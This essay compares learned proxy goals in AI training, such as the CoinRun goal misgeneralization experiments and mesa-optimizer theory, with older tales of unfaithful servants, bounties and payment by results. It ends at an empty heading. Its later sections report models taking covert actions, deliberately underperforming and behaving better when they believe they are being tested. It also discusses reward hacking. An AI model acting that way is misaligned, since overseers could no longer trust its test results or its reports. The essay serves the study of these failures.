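# Learned proxy goals in AI and older worries about servants and agents

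## What a learned proxy goal is, and what it would mean for it to be an old worry

A learned proxy goal is a goal that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires in training and that, during training, was merely correlated with what its makers wanted. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how such systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Informal discussion of it goes back at least to 2016. A 2019 paper supplied definitions, and within two years researchers had deliberately produced the effect in small game-playing programs.

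To many readers, the worry about learned proxy goals sounds like a much older one, the complaint people have always made about those they delegate to. Economists and lawyers call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who acts for them the agent, and some writers on AI treat a system with a goal of its own as one more unfaithful agent. (In machine learning, "agent" just means any program that takes actions in some environment.) Others think the comparison fails because a servant already has interests when hired, while a trained system gets whatever interests it has from training. Who is right depends a good deal on what the training does.

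### How reward produces behavior

Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network uses a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as the picture on a game screen, into a probability for each possible action. The resulting rule for what to do in each situation is called the policy. Before training, the parameters are random, so the network's play looks random too.

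Training on reward, or reinforcement learning, then runs in a loop. The network plays for a while, sampling each action from its current probabilities. A reward function scores what happened. This function is usually a piece of code, but it can also be a second network that predicts how a person would rate the behavior. An update rule then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable, and the loop repeats. For example, suppose a character is at the edge of a pit, and the network gives jumping and walking forward a probability of 0.5 each. In a hundred attempts, the character jumps about fifty times. If each jump leads to 10 points and each step forward leads to a fall and no points, the updates might raise the probability of jumping to 0.6 and later to 0.9, without anyone explaining pits to the network.

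Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the training procedure as a search through possible policies for one that collects the most reward. Programmers write the reward function and the update rule, but they do not write down what the finished network is to pursue. The reward is only a number that the update rule uses, which is one reason to be wary of likening it to wages. If the network acts as though it had an aim, it does so because the parameters that happened to score well produce that behavior.

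### The coin at the end of the level

The standard illustration of a learned proxy goal uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Hitting any obstacle kills the character. A generator can produce any number of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

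Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to find out what such an agent learns to pursue. They trained it on 100,000 levels, with the coin worth 10 points and always next to the wall at the right-hand end. A flawless policy that heads for the coin wherever it is would collect 10 points on every level. So would one that runs to the right-hand end and ignores the coin, so the scores cannot favor either policy. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's built-in leaning toward some patterns over others (its inductive biases) and the luck of the starting parameters.

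Then the researchers moved the coin to a random spot that the character could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, a term from Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) for when a system competently pursues an unintended goal outside its training conditions.

The agent picks up some coins by accident because they lie on its way, so the raw success rate overstates how much it pursues the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper with the same name as the game, repeated the training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% that it would have got anyway. According to the paper, the small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

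"Go to the far end" might mean "move right" or "reach the wall", and these also coincide in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the same system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different proxy from the same training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

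The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or 2,000 levels out of 100,000. If an agent that runs for the end misses the coin in about 45% of those 2,000 levels, as the 2023 baseline suggests, it forgoes roughly 9,000 points out of a million, so a loss of less than 1% of the reward was enough for the update rule to work on.

This evidence doesn't show how common the effect is, because the experimenters designed the levels to produce it. Shah and colleagues concede that their own examples, many of which were also designed for the purpose, provide little evidence of how common it is. More recent work, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), tries to predict which goals a given course of training will produce.

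### The origin of the technical idea

The definitions that these experiments put to use came from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their starting point is a difference between what a thing is optimized to do and what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself is not searching for anything. A trained network may be like the cap, a bundle of habits that happen to work. It may also run a search of its own, comparing possible plans and choosing those that rank high by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and its criterion the mesa-objective. The score that the training uses is the base objective. They put the relation between the two in a pair of formulas:

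$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π_θ for the policy they yield. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The network, on the idealizing assumption that it plans perfectly, selects the policy that is best by its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the left-hand formula. It affects training only through the behavior it leads to, so any two inner objectives that lead to the same behavior on the training data are interchangeable. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue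 and other objects are red.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training might favor the substitute because a proxy takes little computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. The comparison with evolution is older than the paper. Discussions from 2016 onward used the term "optimization daemons", which grew out of thinking about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term partly because of its human overtones. They keep evolution as an illustration but do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. The technical idea therefore included a comparison with living creatures from the beginning, so it is a little odd to treat such comparisons as something outsiders added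 later.

Langosco and colleagues claim that the CoinRun agent acts competently and as if it were pursuing some other reward, but they acknowledge that this does not show that the agent contains a mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues likewise ascribe a goal to a system when its behavior in some setting amounts to performing a task well, and they don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. It seems fair to use this weaker sense of "goal" in historical comparisons too, because an old text should not have to meet a standard that the field's best-known experiment does not meet.

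### Three marks

A learned proxy goal, then, has three marks.

*Origin.* Training must have created the goal, so the system can't have had it beforehand. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI system that seizes control of its own reward to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish and, once it is a grizzly, just takes the fish. The comparison illustrates seizing the reward well, but it doesn't illustrate a goal created by training, because the bear liked fish before its first lesson.

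*Equal reward.* During training, the learned goal earned the same reward as the intended one, or nearly the same, so training did not remove it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, including keys it could no longer use. Collecting keys and opening chests never matched perfectly in training, but because keys were scarce, pursuing them as a goal lost the agent almost no reward.

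One mark of a learned proxy goal is that it still steers the system when conditions change. A system that merely breaks down lacks this mark. The phenomenon is worth naming because the system competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew it. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was simply incompetence. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly past every obstacle and kept incurring penalties, even though its input included its past rewards. It did far worse than it would have by playing randomly.

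### Reward hacking and badly written objectives

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at the task the reward was meant to measure. If a bug in CoinRun let the character touch the coin over and over for 10 points each time, an agent that stood there doing so would be hacking the reward. By contrast, an agent that runs past a displaced coin loses points under the same reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction, noting that the unwanted behavior scores highly when the reward is misspecified and poorly when the goal is misgeneralized.

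The formal definitions support this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews one under which a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is actually better. That definition doesn't mention a goal. In CoinRun, the reward and the true objective are the same, so no such pair of policies exists, yet the agent still went wrong. Reward hacking is a behavior, and a system may engage in it without having a lasting goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that it can arise in otherwise well-behaved models from an imperfect reward and enough optimization pressure. Whether a habit of hacking can become a goal is an empirical question, which researchers took up in 2025 and 2026.

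A badly written objective is a mistake by the designers. Shah and colleagues distinguish between wishes (what the designers have in mind), blueprint (the objective they build the system with) and behavior (the objective that best describes what the system does). King Midas, whose request turned his food to gold, had a gap between wishes and blueprint, while CoinRun has one between blueprint and behavior. AI researchers often call closing the first gap outer alignment and closing the second inner alignment, terms that go back to Hubinger and colleagues.

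Writers in the field do not always distinguish these. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" under which others discuss reward hacking. Real cases can also be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues consider InstructGPT, an early language model that gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store, although its makers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The answer alone does not reveal the cause. Perhaps the training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" had earned the same reward as "give an informative answer to harmless questions". Or perhaps the raters, who were told to put helpfulness first, would have preferred the robbery advice, in which case the reward itself was at fault.

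One might also object that the coin's fixed position was part of the task specification. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes, about reward hacking, that reward definitions and environment constraints jointly specify a task. By that reasoning, the CoinRun experimenters did write a bad objective, but in the levels rather than the reward code. The objection has some merit, and it makes the boundary between a bad objective and a learned proxy goal less clear than the terms suggest. Still, the two faults need different repairs. No improvement to the reward code would have helped, because it already rewarded only the coin.

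### What "we have seen this before" could mean

The claim that learned proxy goals are an old worry has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and people often treat evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

The weakest version of the claim is that people have long worried that whoever acts for them may not do what they want. Almost any complaint about a servant or an official is evidence for that. Bengio and colleagues write that the difficulty of specifying unacceptable behavior is "not new to humanity", and point to corporations that find loopholes in the law. They are surely right. But their example concerns rules with gaps in them, so it is a precedent for badly written objectives, and someone who thinks learned goals are a new worry could accept it.

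A bolder version claims that the old and new worries share a structure, in which a proxy tracks its target under some conditions but not others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AI systems to the residents of Hanoi who, when offered a reward for rat tails, cut off the tails and let the rats go. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI Systems* (2026) uses hospitals that optimize satisfaction metrics instead of diagnostic accuracy to argue for similar dynamics in trained models. A case supports the structural claim only if we can identify the target, the proxy, what linked them and what separated them. We also need to know whether anyone's ends changed. The people of Hanoi presumably wanted money both before and after the bounty was introduced, so their case shows a proxy failing without anyone acquiring a new end.

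The strongest version of the claim that this is an old worry holds that the mechanism and the remedies are both the same. In each case, selection on conduct alone shaped a goal inside the agent, and what works against this in machines would work, or did work, in the older case. Reports of conduct can't establish all this. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out that AI systems with very different motivations can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. Its sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, distinguishes systems that seek reward itself, systems that play along for the sake of some remote aim, and "kludges" that pursue proxies for their own sake. These systems may all look alike during training, just as a steward who is honest from habit may look like one who is honest because the master checks on him. To bear on the mechanism,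 a source has to include something about how the goal arose.

Comparing remedies gives a sharper test, because a remedy for one problem can fail on another. Shah and colleagues suggest training under more varied conditions, keeping several candidate policies and deferring to people where the policies disagree, and looking inside the network to check that good behavior has good reasons. They don't suggest larger rewards. If the CoinRun experimenters had raised the value of the coin from 10 points to 100, the two policies would still have tied, at ten million points each. Closer supervision during training would have revealed nothing, since the agent did everything right. Moving the coin in one level out of fifty made the difference. If an older author recommended changing what the trainee encounters while learning, because of how the trainee's goals form, that would be strong evidence for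 the strongest claim, whereas an author who recommended higher wages and a stricter overseer had a different problem in mind.

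## Unfaithful servants: divided interests and literal obedience

Most older writing about servants makes one of two complaints. Either the servant pursues his own interests at the master's expense, or he does exactly what he was told and it turns out not to be what the master wanted. These problems are easy to confuse, because a clever servant can use the letter of his orders to get his own way, but they need different remedies. A more carefully worded order may help if the servant misunderstood his master, but it does little if he understood and wanted something else.

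### Servants with interests of their own

In the Gospel of Luke (16:1–8), Jesus tells of a rich man who hears that his steward, the servant who manages his property, has been wasting it. The rich man demands the accounts and gives him notice. The steward says to himself, "I cannot dig; to beg I am ashamed" (King James Version). He hopes his master's debtors will take him into their houses once he is out of work, so he calls them in and reduces their debts while he still has the authority. He tells a man who owes a hundred measures of oil to write fifty on the bill, and a man who owes a hundred measures of wheat to write eighty. Surprisingly, the master praises him for his shrewdness.

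The steward wanted food and a roof before he was anyone's steward, so the parable lacks the mark of origin. It fits the other two marks better. While his position was secure, serving the master reasonably well also kept him fed, so the two goals mostly called for the same conduct (though the charge of waste suggests that they never overlapped completely). The notice of dismissal separated them, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun, and the steward then pursued his own goal very competently. But anyone who knew what people need could have predicted roughly what he would do, without knowing how he had learned his job. Some ancient authors describe training a steward to be loyal, but Luke gives no hint of such training here.

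Jonathan Swift describes pettier disloyalty in *Directions to Servants* (1745), a mock manual for every post in the household from butler to governess. He advises servants sent to buy something never to haggle, because paying the full price honors the master and may earn the servant a few shillings. He also tells them to do only the job they were hired for, so a butler whose master asks him to shut the stable door should answer that he doesn't understand horses.

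The wants behind this advice are money and ease, and again the servants had them before they were hired. But the joke of writing the advice as a manual suggests that servants could also learn what to want on the job. A new footman might arrive wanting only his wages and learn from the butler what else to want. That seems closer to a learned goal, although his fellow servants would be teaching him deliberately, behind the master's back. In CoinRun, the agent learned its goal through the designers' own reward, and everyone involved was trying to produce an agent that went for the coin.

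One of Swift's rules illustrates the other complaint, literal obedience. Masters constantly tell servants to shut the door behind them. Swift reasons that a door must be opened before it can be shut, so the least trouble is to do neither. A servant who is nagged too often to forget the order should slam the door hard enough to shake the room, to remind the master and lady "that you observe their Directions".

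### Obedience to the letter

The fullest ancient treatment of this trick is a comic biography, probably from the first or second century, that Lloyd Daly translated into English as the *Anonymous Life of Aesop* (1961). Aesop is the slave of Xanthus, a philosopher on Samos who is vain about his skill with words. Xanthus orders him to do nothing more and nothing less than he is told, and Aesop decides to give him "a lesson in how to give orders".

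The lesson takes up the rest of the day. Xanthus tells Aesop to bring the oil flask and towels to the bath. Aesop brings the flask empty. When Xanthus asks where the oil is, Aesop answers that it is at home, since the order mentioned a flask but no oil, and a slave who exceeded his instructions could expect a beating. Xanthus then meets some friends and sends Aesop home to "cook us lentil", this time with detailed instructions: put it in the pot, add water, put the pot on the hearth, put wood underneath, light it, and blow on it if it starts to go out. Aesop follows every step and boils one lentil.

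Xanthus brings his friends home and asks Aesop for something to drink for men right from the bath, so Aesop fills a pitcher from the bathtub. When Xanthus asks for the footbath, Aesop brings an empty basin. Xanthus then asks whether the lentil is done, and Aesop brings him a single lentil on a spoon. Xanthus eats it, says it is cooked and orders dinner, and the guests are served plain broth. Aesop points out that Xanthus had said "lentil", not "lentils". He later explains that he would have served properly if Xanthus had not laid down the law so literally, and that the experience should help Xanthus avoid mistakes in the classroom.

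The story partly resembles what can happen when programmers write a reward function. Xanthus wanted dinner but specified a cooked lentil, leaving a gap between what Shah and colleagues call wishes and blueprint. His long instructions about the pot and the fire left out the point that mattered. But Aesop knew all along that his master wanted a meal for several people. He wanted to avoid a beating and teach Xanthus a lesson, and he had both aims before anyone mentioned lentils. The story also lacks the mark of equal reward, because cooking a single lentil and cooking dinner had different results from the first time Aesop got the order.

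Aesop's private motive is even clearer in a later episode. He bears a grudge against Xanthus's wife, who mocked him when he arrived and trampled some vegetables he had been given. When Xanthus, dining out, gives him some food to take "to her who loves me", Aesop shows it to the wife and then feeds it to the dog. He later tells Xanthus that a wife will demand her dowry back over a little food, but a dog will return wagging its tail after a thrashing. Aesop uses literal obedience to take revenge, and he can truthfully say that he did as he was told.

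Xanthus does try to improve his wording. When he asks for the finest food imaginable, Aesop serves a dinner consisting entirely of pigs' tongues, arguing that nothing is finer than the tongue because all philosophy and law depend on it. Xanthus then asks, in front of his students, for the most worthless food there is. Aesop serves tongues again, since the tongue is also behind every plot and war. No wording would have protected Xanthus from a servant determined to misread it. Xanthus finally asks Aesop to serve him in good faith, and Aesop promises to show him what a faithful servant can be. The next day, Xanthus sends him to see whether the baths are crowded, and Aesop reports that only one man is there. The baths are in fact crowded, but Aesop counts only the man who moved a stone that everybody was tripping over.

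If the *Anonymous Life of Aesop* suggests a remedy, it is good faith and a less severe master. Lawyers later turned something like good faith into a duty to read instructions sensibly. These remedies would not have helped the CoinRun experimenters much, because their agent held no grudge and was not pretending to misunderstand what they meant.

Till Eulenspiegel, the trickster of a German collection first printed in the early sixteenth century, takes the orders of one employer after another literally. In the version retold by the Magic Lantern Society, a tailor points to a window and says "enter there", and Till jumps through it. A cook warns him not to put the roast too near the fire, so he takes it down to the cellar. When the cook orders him to clear the house, he carries out everything in it. In another tale, Till asks a baker who has just hired him what to bake. The baker replies sarcastically,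 "Owls and monkeys!", and Till bakes them. In Spellbinders' *When Till Eulenspiegel Baked Owls and Monkeys*, he then sells them all in the town square at a handsome profit, while the baker runs after him to charge him for the firewood. The baker made the mistake of saying something he didn't mean, but Till acted on it because he wanted a joke and a profit.

In one story in Stein Collectors International's *The Tales of Till Eulenspiegel*, Till is the trainer. He undertakes to teach a donkey to read, expecting that either he or the donkey will die before the time runs out, and he draws a good wage in the meantime. He puts an old psalm book in the manger with oats between the pages. The donkey learns to turn the pages with its tongue, and when it finds no more oats it brays "Eee aah". Till then invites the rector who is paying him to see the donkey's progress. Given a book with no oats in it,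 the donkey turns the pages and brays, and Till can present this as promising early progress with the vowels.

Of all these tales, this one looks most like machine training. A reward shapes the donkey's behavior, and the behavior resembles the skill the rector is paying for, though the resemblance would end if he asked the donkey to read a psalm. But the donkey has learned a way to get oats, which it already liked, and it will presumably lose interest in books if it stops finding oats in them. The story would have all three marks only if the donkey came to care about turning pages and kept turning them even in a field full of oats. The rector uses a faulty measure, accepting braying as evidence of reading, and Till exploits it.

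### From slaves to artificial servants

Both complaints passed into stories about artificial servants. In *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (*Science Fiction Studies*, 2011), LaGrandeur argues that the rebellious and dangerous artificial slave is an archetype throughout Western history. He traces doubts about controlling such slaves from ancient Greek sources through the Middle Ages and the Renaissance to modern fiction and to systems theory, which he calls the basis for real AI. He finds the same paradox in each period: people enjoy extending their own powers but fear that their creations will replace them.

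Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation* puts the origin of these stories much later, arguing that the robot revolt plot grew directly out of nineteenth-century anxieties about slave reprisals. Both accounts can be true, since an old theme may become urgent for new reasons. Neither explains much about learned goals, though. Someone who fears reprisals assumes that slaves want their freedom, and explaining that desire requires no theory of training. LaGrandeur's paradox is about the master's feelings. It shows that the unease is old, which supports only the weakest version of the claim that all this has happened before.

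Not all early artificial servants rebel. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a chapter of the book *Artificial Women*, recalls that in the *Iliad* the god Hephaestus has two moving gold statues that simply help him with his work. The same chapter describes two American stories of the 1890s in which the trouble is mechanical. M. L. Campbell's electric maid (1893) has push buttons for its tasks, but it also lifts people up without warning and chases a policeman. Elizabeth Bellamy's automatic housemaid (1899) dusts and makes beds at alarming speed, then tears the beds up, won't stop sweeping and knocks over a child, until the family sends it back to the factory for improvements. Campbell's machine seems merely to malfunction. Bellamy's is more interesting because part of the trouble is that it does its job without any sense of when the job is finished. This is literal obedience, but unlike Aesop, the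 maid doesn't understand what the family wanted. Its sweeping is not a learned goal, though, because the inventor built it in.

The most instructive case is Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that introduced the word "robot". It was written in 1920 and translated into English by 1923. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance. Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the inventor left out everything that did not contribute to work. He claims that the robots are enormously intelligent but have no soul. When Helena asks one of them, Sulla, whether she would let herself be cut to pieces, Sulla says yes. If nobody blew the noon whistle, the robots would go on working. Now and then, one throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this "Robot's Cramp", treat it as a breakdown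 and send the robot to the stamping mill, but Helena suspects an inner struggle.

Ten years later, the robots revolt and kill nearly all of humanity. Helena had wanted them to be more like people, and Dr. Gall, the head of the physiological department, had secretly changed their formula to please her. He altered only a few hundred robots, but that supplied enough leaders for a revolt. Čapek traces the revolt to this change, though he could easily have traced it to a failure at the factory's institute for the psychological training of robots. The robots' new goals do come from their makers, which brings them closer to a learned goal than the steward's wish for a roof. But Gall deliberately gave the robots the capacity for these goals, rather than a training process selecting the goals because they happened to go along with good work.

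Dr. Gall's robots break their fingers in machinery because it doesn't hurt, so he is also developing nerves that will make them feel pain, which he describes as an automatic protection against damage. The child in Hubinger and colleagues' example, who dislikes stubbing a toe, also relies on pain as a shortcut for avoiding damage. Čapek's play thus includes the idea of a creature guided by a useful substitute for what its maker cares about. But Dr. Gall chooses the substitute and sets out to install it, whereas nobody chooses a learned proxy goal.

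### Wiener's slave and Wiener's learning machine

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) draws on both traditions. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He observes that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposes that many clever Greek slaves dominated duller Roman owners, and he expects machines to come closer to dominance as they improve.

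This is more a conjecture than an argument, and Wiener names no actual Greek or Roman as an example. It also assumes that the slave has wishes that his intelligence helps him satisfy. Domin's sales pitch in *R.U.R.* describes the combination that Wiener rules out, a worker with great intelligence and no will. Even in the play, such workers rebel only after their formula is changed. Intelligence explains how a servant might gain control over a master, but not why the servant would want to or where that want came from.

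Wiener treats literal obedience separately, using tales in which magic grants requests literally. A sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation from the factory where his son has just died in the machinery. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concludes that if we can't intervene once a machine is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

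That sentence is about a purpose people put into the machine, so it is a warning about badly written objectives. Wiener also discusses machines that learn, and here he comes closer to the modern idea than any of the storytellers. He explains that the simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to things like the number and mobility of its pieces and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time, reviews its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games it won, and plays on with the new ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. But it still played the end of the game clumsily because it used the same strategy throughout, and weights that suited a crowded board were less relevant when few pieces remained.

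The machine's learned preferences went along with winning in most positions but served less well once few pieces were left. A sceptic could fairly say that this example has two of the marks and part of another. It lacks the competent pursuit of something else. The machine played its endgames poorly, which makes it more like the agent that got stuck with its view upside down than the one that ran expertly past the coin. Wiener blames the way the program was set up and suggests having it work out a separate policy for the endgame, which is somewhat like changing what a system learns from. When he discusses danger, he writes about learned strategies that people can't follow in time and purposes that people specified badly, but he does not suggest that learning might supply the purpose.

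*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, notes a "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's long-running discussions of AI risk. It quotes his warning that a machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing national survival, if the rules for victory don't match what we want for our country. The overlap is real, but the quoted passage is about rules that someone wrote rather than learned goals. Historians of ideas have argued over the standards for deciding whether a near miss of this kind should count as an anticipation.

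### When the master is watching

The best evidence for the view that the worry is old comes from early writing about servants who behave differently when watched. The Letter to the Ephesians (6:5–6) tells slaves to obey their masters "not with eyeservice, as menpleasers", but from the heart. Eye-service, which the author assumes readers will recognize, is work that a servant does well when the master is watching and badly or not at all when he isn't.

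The *Anonymous Life of Aesop* has a neat example. A master entrusts some fine figs to a slave called Agathopous, who eats one or two and badly wants the rest but doesn't quite dare. Then a fellow slave points out that they can blame Aesop, who at this stage of the story is unable to speak. Agathopous's appetite has not changed, only his estimate of the chance of getting caught, and the figs are soon gone. (Aesop clears himself by drinking warm water and bringing it up again, then gets the master to make the others do the same. It is a test of what is inside them, which their good behavior in front of the master can't fake.)

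In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained the models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert action and deception, and tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its o4-mini.

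Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that some of this improvement came from the models recognizing the tests. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the models often remarked that the situation looked like a test. To find out whether this suspicion affected their behavior, the researchers manipulated the models' awareness of being evaluated. Covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was being evaluated and more common when it did not.

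The sceptic is right about behavior, where the parallel is more than a loose resemblance. In both cases, conduct depends on whether the agent believes it is being observed, even if that belief is wrong, and good conduct during an inspection is weak evidence about conduct at other times. The remedies also overlap a little. Ephesians tells slaves to act from the right reasons, and the training was an attempt to make models reason from principles instead of just producing approved behavior. Ephesians also reminds slaves that they have a master in heaven, who presumably always sees them. The equivalent for an AI system would be to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use.

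The parallel does much less to explain where the behavior comes from. An eye-servant dislikes toil and fears punishment, as most people do, and needs no training to feel either. The models' behavior has several possible explanations. Training may have rewarded them for following rules mostly in situations that looked like tests. In that case, "follow the rules when this looks like a test" would have earned the same reward as "follow the rules", and if the narrower rule then guided a model competently in ordinary use, it would have all three marks of a learned proxy goal. Or a model might be behaving well under evaluation to protect some other aim, whose origin we would still need to explain. The models may also have picked up the pattern from the human writing they learn from, in which people behave better when someone is watching.

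The Apollo and OpenAI percentages fit all of these explanations. To decide between them, researchers would have to change the training, for instance by rewarding rule-following in many situations that don't look like tests, and see whether the sensitivity to being watched goes away.

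## Payment by a measure: bounties, school grants and reward hacking

A master who can't watch his servants all day can pay them for results instead. He then has to pay for something he can count, which is rarely exactly what he wants. Someone who wants fewer rats may have to pay for rat tails, and someone who wants literate children may have to pay for examination passes. People game such a measure when they produce what is counted without producing what it was supposed to indicate.

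Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness in the rewards that developers use to train AI models. They write a reward as $e(x,y) = C(z; x, y)$, where x is the task, y is the model's response, and z stands for everything people care about in that response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. C compresses all of this into a single score, which discards information, so very different responses can get the same score. A flawed grader might give a fabricated argument as many points as a valid proof, and the fabrication usually takes less work. Similarly, an official who counts rat tails can't tell from a tail whether the rat is dead.

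### A cent for every tail

Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, came across the Hanoi bounty by accident in the spring of 1995 while working in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. To amuse himself, he called up a file titled "Destruction of Animals in the City". In Franceschini's interview *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2020), he recalls that it contained about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The daily totals started at a few hundred, soon were commonly between 7,000 and 14,000, and peaked at over 20,000 before falling to nothing. The file contained no explanation, so Vann spent years piecing the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

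The French had installed modern sewers in the 1890s, mainly for their own quarter. Brown rats arriving by ship and train from China found the sewers an ideal home, and some climbed the pipes and came out of the toilets. Researchers had recently linked rats and their fleas to bubonic plague, which was spreading from southern China, and health officials panicked. The city's sewer workers refused to hunt rats underground and went on strike, so the authorities offered a bounty.

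In Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), Vann explains that French officials in Hanoi asked for only the tails, at about a penny each, because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. Tails arrived by the thousand. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, suspicion grew as weeks passed with no noticeable drop in rats or plague. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Villagers in the suburbs had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

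The target of the rat bounty was fewer rats, and the proxy was tails. The two were linked because nobody normally had a reason to cut the tail off a living rat. The bounty gave people a reason, so the payment itself broke the link it relied on. In CoinRun, by contrast, the experimenters rather than the reward broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, by moving the coin.

The story is unusually well documented, but the daily totals are not a reliable count of dead rats. Officials compiled them, and to the extent that they counted tails, some of the hundreds of thousands of rats recorded were still alive, and others would never have been born without the bounty. The rat catchers' motives are also less certain than the usual account suggests. Vann sees the episode as Vietnamese resistance to colonial rule, so some of the catchers may have enjoyed cheating the French as well as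 earning money.

A similar story about cobras in colonial India is better known but is best treated as a legend. In the story, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "cobra effect" for a class of failures but refers to the original as a "supposed situation".

### Eight shillings for every child

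Forty years before the rat bounty, the British government began paying schools by results. Churches and voluntary societies ran most of England's elementary schools for the poor, with help from government grants. Robert Lowe, the minister responsible for education, introduced the Revised Code of 1862, which made most of a school's grant depend on an annual examination. The school received four shillings a year per pupil, based on average attendance. It could earn another eight shillings for each child over six who had attended regularly, but it lost a third of that sum for each test the child failed in reading, writing or arithmetic. A regular attender over six therefore brought the school between four and twelve shillings, depending on the results.

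The poet Matthew Arnold earned his living as a school inspector and had to help administer this scheme. He attacked it in an 1862 essay, *The Twice-Revised Code*, and again in his official reports. In his report for 1867, he complained that teaching had become less intelligent, spirited and inventive, and he blamed a system that made two-thirds of the grant depend on a mechanical examination. He also reported that teachers could, with ingenious preparation, get children through the examination without their really knowing how to read, write or do sums. For instance, a child who had used the same reading book all year might recite a page of it from memory.

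Arnold made two complaints. The first was that schools neglected whatever the examination left out. A child who could read but had learned no history deserved to pass in reading, so the measure was accurate but too narrow. The second was that a child could pass in reading without being able to read. Only the second complaint describes reward hacking in the full sense, because the school scored well while failing at what the score was supposed to measure.

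The government was about to offer extra grants for subjects such as grammar, geography and history, and Arnold predicted that teachers would learn to get children through those examinations too without the children knowing the subjects. He thought the teachers would eventually beat the inspectors in a game of mechanical contrivances. He had noticed that adding more tests of the same kind would give teachers more tests to beat, and people who write tests for AI models have been rediscovering this.

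### General statements

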